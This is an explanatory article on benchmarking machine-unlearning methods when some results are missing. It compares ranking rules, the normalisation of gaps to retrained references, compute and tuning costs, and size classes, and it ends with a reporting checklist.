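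## Ranking methods when some results are missing

Suppose a benchmark has two small settings and two large ones. It scores each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means the unlearned model matches the retrained reference. Method C needs too much memory for the large settings, as neural tangent kernel forgetting did in the 2023 SCRUB comparison. The numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Small 1 | Small 2 | Large 1 | Large 2 | Mean of available scores |
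|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.865 |
| Method B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.845 |
| Method C | 0.90 | 0.90 | could not run | could not run | 0.900 |

C has the highest mean, although A beats it in both settings where C ran. C's mean leaves out the large settings, where A and B score lower. C's coverage is 50%, while A and B have 100%.

### Five rules and three different orders

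The simplest remedy is to compare methods only in the settings they all share. In the two small settings, A averages 0.940, C 0.900 and B 0.875. This treats the three methods equally, but it leaves out both large settings, where B beats A, only because C could not run there. In a benchmark with twenty methods, a few that don't scale would limit the comparison to the smallest settings, and methods with different limits might have no settings in common.

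Counting pairwise wins uses more of the data, because each pair of methods can be compared on every setting they share. A beats C 2–0, C beats B 2–0, and A and B draw 2–2. A therefore wins 67% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 33%. This rule ignores the size of each win and assumes that the settings a pair shares are representative. It can also produce a cyclic ranking. If the benchmark added a third large setting and B won it, B would beat A 3–2, but A would still beat C, and C would still beat B because they share only small settings.

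Another rule ranks a method last wherever it fails to run. C then has an average rank of 2.50, behind A with 1.50 and B with 2.00. This is about right for a company that must unlearn at the larger size, since if a method can't run, the company has to keep the original model or retrain. But the rule is unfair to a method that is absent for another reason, such as an experimenter's limited budget. It also favours methods that finish but aren't useful. In the large SCRUB experiments, Fisher forgetting took several times as long as retraining, yet it would have ranked above the kernel method.

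A statistical approach comes from Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*. It considers every complete ranking that agrees with the observed order and gives each one the same weight. In both large settings B came first and A second, so C could have come first, second or third. In general, a method that came kth among the n methods that ran beats a missing method in a share

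$$1-\frac{k}{n+1}$$

of the possible rankings. B therefore beats C in two-thirds of them, and A beats C in one-third. When two methods are both missing, each beats the other in half. The approach adds up these shares over all settings and ranks the methods by Borda count, which gives a method one point for every rival it beats. A gets 4.67 points, C 4.00 and B 3.33, which correspond to the average ranks in the last row below.

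| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of available scores | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.900 | C, A, B |
| Mean over shared settings | 0.940 | 0.875 | 0.900 | A, C, B |
| Share of pairwise comparisons won | 67% | 33% | 50% | A, C, B |
| Average rank, failure counts as last | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | A, B, C |
| Average rank over all possible rankings | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | A, C, B |

A comes first under every rule except the plain mean, but the order of B and C depends on the rule. The statistical approach puts C ahead of B because it gives a missing method, on average, a middle rank. If C had run in the large settings and come last, its average rank would have been 2.50. Any method that would finish below the middle can improve its rank by skipping a setting.

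Himmi and colleagues tested their approach by deleting scores at random from four benchmarks of language systems and checking how well the new ranking agreed with the full one. When a moderate share of the scores was missing, the rank correlation was more than 10 points higher with their approach than with the plain mean. That is good evidence that the approach handles scattered gaps, such as those left by crashed jobs. But random deletion removes good and bad results alike, and they did not test the gaps left by a method that doesn't scale, which is missing results for large settings where it might well have done worse.

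They also give a formula for the uncertainty in a pairwise comparison. After z comparisons, the share of wins is uncertain by

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2z}},$$

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.1, two wins out of two have an uncertainty of 0.76, so A's record against C is still compatible with an even contest. Even an unbroken run of wins would have to cover five settings to rule that out, and a method that wins three-quarters of the time would need 19. *Deep Unlearn* has nine combinations of dataset and network.

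When results are missing because of scale, reporting a range of possible ranks requires fewer assumptions than reporting a single rank. C would come first overall, with an average rank of 1.50, if it won both large settings, and last, with 2.50, if it lost both. A benchmark can also report the score C would need in the large settings to equal A's mean. C would need to average 0.83, which is 0.07 lower than in the small settings. A's score dropped by 0.15 and B's by 0.06, so C's mean could plausibly be above or below A's.

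### Putting different settings on one scale

Ranks discard the size of the differences between methods. Averaging scores keeps it, but only makes sense if a one-point difference means the same thing in every setting. A first step toward making scores comparable is to subtract the score of each setting's own retrained reference. The next is to measure how much retrained models differ from one another.

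Khalil and colleagues ran every method, including retraining, ten times. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, their method CoUn had an average gap of 0.25 points and NoT had 0.30. They describe this 0.05-point difference as a 16.7% improvement. The retrained models themselves had a spread of 0.58 points in attack score and 0.24 points in test accuracy, so the two methods are effectively tied in this setting.

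Dividing each gap by the spread of the retrained models makes gaps comparable across settings. Fine-tuning's gap in forget accuracy is 1.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.87 on CIFAR-100, or about 4 and 15 times the spread. The calculation fails when the retrained models hardly vary. On CIFAR-10, they classified 100.00% of the retain set correctly with a spread of 0.00, so SalUn's gap of 0.90 points would count as infinitely large. A benchmark that uses this unit needs a minimum spread and should also report the gap in points.

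Yong and colleagues used their ten retrained models for a more careful test. They resampled the models 10,000 times, recalculated the range of normal variation each time, and counted how often an unlearned model fell outside it. They treated a rate of at least 95% as a detected mismatch, a rate of at most 5% as no sign of one, and anything between as inconclusive. They then checked the test on a separate retrained model. It fell outside the range less than 2% of the time on five of the six measures, but 18% of the time on the sixth, which compares the directions in which unlearning and retraining move the network's representations of forgotten images. A correctly retrained model can therefore get an inconclusive result, so such a result does not by itself show a flaw in an unlearning method.

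Six of the seven unlearning methods showed a mismatch on all six measures. The exception was POUR-P, which edits representations directly and had inconclusive results on two measures of the retain set. The test can detect a mismatch but can't confirm that unlearning succeeded, because a model inside the range may still hold traces that these measures miss. It would be reasonable to rank all methods inside the range as tied.

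The untouched model marks the other end of the scale. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) train language models to sort requests, such as those from bank customers, into named categories. They measure the distance between a model's probabilities and those of the retrained reference. Their progress score is the share of the untouched model's distance that a method removes, like the share calculated from ToW for the vision transformers. It is negative if the method increases that distance. SimNPO, with hyperparameters chosen on the banking data, scored −0.46 on the first group of categories that Wu and Lim tried to remove from a second dataset.

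As with ToW, this share is unstable when the untouched model starts close to the reference. In one test, offering the model 24 categories instead of 151 reduced the untouched model's distance from 0.298 to 0.039. An error of 0.02 in the unlearned model's distance would then change its progress by 0.51 instead of 0.07. For this reason, Wu and Lim report absolute distances alongside progress. They also measured the background variation between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. For their main test model, removing a random 5% of the examples changed the retrained model's outputs by no more than about twice this variation. They left that task out of the final comparison of methods because there was so little to unlearn.

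### Cost as part of the result

The NeurIPS competition graded running time as pass or fail. Reporting each method's compute alongside its score preserves more information. Khalil and colleagues count the arithmetic operations each method needs. The table gives their counts, in units of 10¹⁵ operations, for a ViT on CIFAR-100 with a random 10% of the data removed.

| Method | Average gap | Computation | Share of retraining |
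|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 86.83 | 100% |
| CoUn | 3.80 | 19.29 | 22% |
| NegGrad+ | 3.98 | 11.58 | 13% |
| SalUn | 4.03 | 5.10 | 6% |
| L1-sparse | 6.09 | 14.47 | 17% |
| NoT | 9.20 | 8.68 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 14.78 | 5.79 | 7% |

SalUn needs the least computation and has a smaller gap to retraining than L1-sparse, NoT and fine-tuning. CoUn comes 0.23 points closer to retraining than SalUn but uses 3.8 times as much computation, a trade-off that a ranking by gap alone would not show. In a separate test with ResNet-18, Khalil and colleagues gave methods equal computation and found that adding CoUn's training objective to other methods still improved them.

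The computation an unlearning method needs relative to retraining also depends on the size of the forget set. Retraining ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes 27.37 units when 10% of the data is removed and 15.24 when half is removed. SalUn needs slightly less computation in the second case, but the amount rises from 32% to 51% of what retraining needs.

Time measurements should cover the whole run. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a 2025 thesis, compares methods by seconds per epoch, but its experiments ran SCRUB for 10 epochs, SalUn for 15 and SCAR for 25. Two methods with the same time per epoch could differ in total time by a factor of 2.5. Reports should also give two memory figures, the peak during unlearning and the amount that training must store for later use.

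Tuning can take more computation than retraining. One CoUn run on CIFAR-10 takes 29% as much computation as retraining, so a search with four runs takes more than retraining once, and a search with 100 runs takes as much as retraining 29 times. A company could spread that computation over many deletion requests, but only if the same hyperparameters keep working.

Some methods also need computationally intensive preparation. *Learning to Unlearn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces L2UL, which trains a small network to predict the weights that retraining would produce. Its inputs are the original weights and numerical summaries of the training data and the forget set. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, L2UL removed ten images about 2,000 times faster than retraining.

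That figure excludes the preparation. To train the predicting network, Zhang and colleagues take a random sample of the data, train one model on the whole sample and another on part of it, and repeat this 1,000 times by default. For small neural networks, they usually sample 3,000 examples, so the 2,000 models process almost 6 million examples per epoch. For HIGGS, a physics dataset with 11 million examples, this takes less computation than retraining once. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the same defaults would take nearly as much computation as retraining 120 times if every model trained for the same number of epochs. L2UL would then start to save computation only after about 120 deletion requests.

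### Comparing methods within size classes

Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning is not one task, and propose four classes based on the size of the model and the dataset.

| | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple model** | Retraining is feasible and often preferable | A lightweight method such as L2UL is enough |
| **Complex model** | Retraining is costly although the data are limited | The hardest case, which includes large language models |

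Separate rankings for each class would remove many empty cells. They could rank neural tangent kernel forgetting against other methods on small datasets without penalizing it for the settings it can't handle. Someone with a simple model and millions of records could also go straight to the relevant results.

A method can win a class too easily. The proposal gives no numerical limits, so researchers could define a class that suits their own method or has few strong competitors. The L2UL experiments show how little such a win might mean. In one test, Zhang and colleagues removed a single example from a network with ten hidden neurons. When the dataset has millions of examples, an untouched model would have almost exactly the same accuracy as a retrained one, so researchers can't tell from accuracy whether a method has forgotten anything. On HIGGS, L2UL was 398,000 times faster than retraining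 but less accurate, so it was probably less accurate than the untouched model too. In another test, with 1,000 examples removed from the medical dataset Sepsis, the unlearned network gave every example the same label.

Setting the limits for each size category before any experiment would reduce this risk. The limits should cover the number of output classes as well as the numbers of weights and examples, because the kernel matrix grows with output classes and examples. Each category's ranking should include retraining and the untouched model. Researchers should also try each method in the next larger category and report the attempt even if it fails.

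### Explaining the empty cells

An empty cell in a results table can mean that a method ran out of memory, does not apply to the task, failed, or was never tried. A ranking should treat these cases differently, so a benchmark should give the reason for each empty cell. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, for example, compares its class-unlearning method with ten others on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but with only three on TinyImageNet, and explains that this was "due to computational constraints".

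The choice of those three affects the comparison. The thesis scores resistance to a membership inference attack from 0 to 100, with retraining at 100. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the three methods it kept for TinyImageNet scored between 86 and 89, while four of the seven it dropped scored above 97. The new method scored 100 on TinyImageNet, compared with 84 to 88 for the other three, but those three were already behind four of the dropped methods on CIFAR-100. If a budget allows only three competitors in a large setting, they should be the methods that did best in smaller settings.

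In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim publish a map with one row for each of 21 language models and one column for each of six experiments. It marks one model as excluded, because they could not reload its saved weights reproducibly, and shows a dash where they did not run an experiment. SimNPO met their criterion for successful unlearning on 19 of the 20 remaining models, but the map shows that they repeated the test with a second random seed on only five of the 20, and SimNPO succeeded on three of those. Their records of computing time are incomplete, so they do not calculate a speed-up over retraining.

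### A reporting checklist

- Give each method's coverage, and mark every empty cell as too large, not applicable, failed, excluded or not tried.
- Show the results for shared settings separately from those that only some methods have.
- If there is an overall ranking, state how it treats missing results and whether the order changes when they count as best or as worst.
- Report the scores of the untouched model and the retrained reference in every setting.
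- Train several retrained models, report their spread, and treat smaller differences between methods as ties.
- Give the total time and computation as a share of retraining, along with peak memory and stored data.
- Report preparation and tuning separately, including the number of trials and the data used to choose among them.
- Set the limits of any size class before running the experiments.
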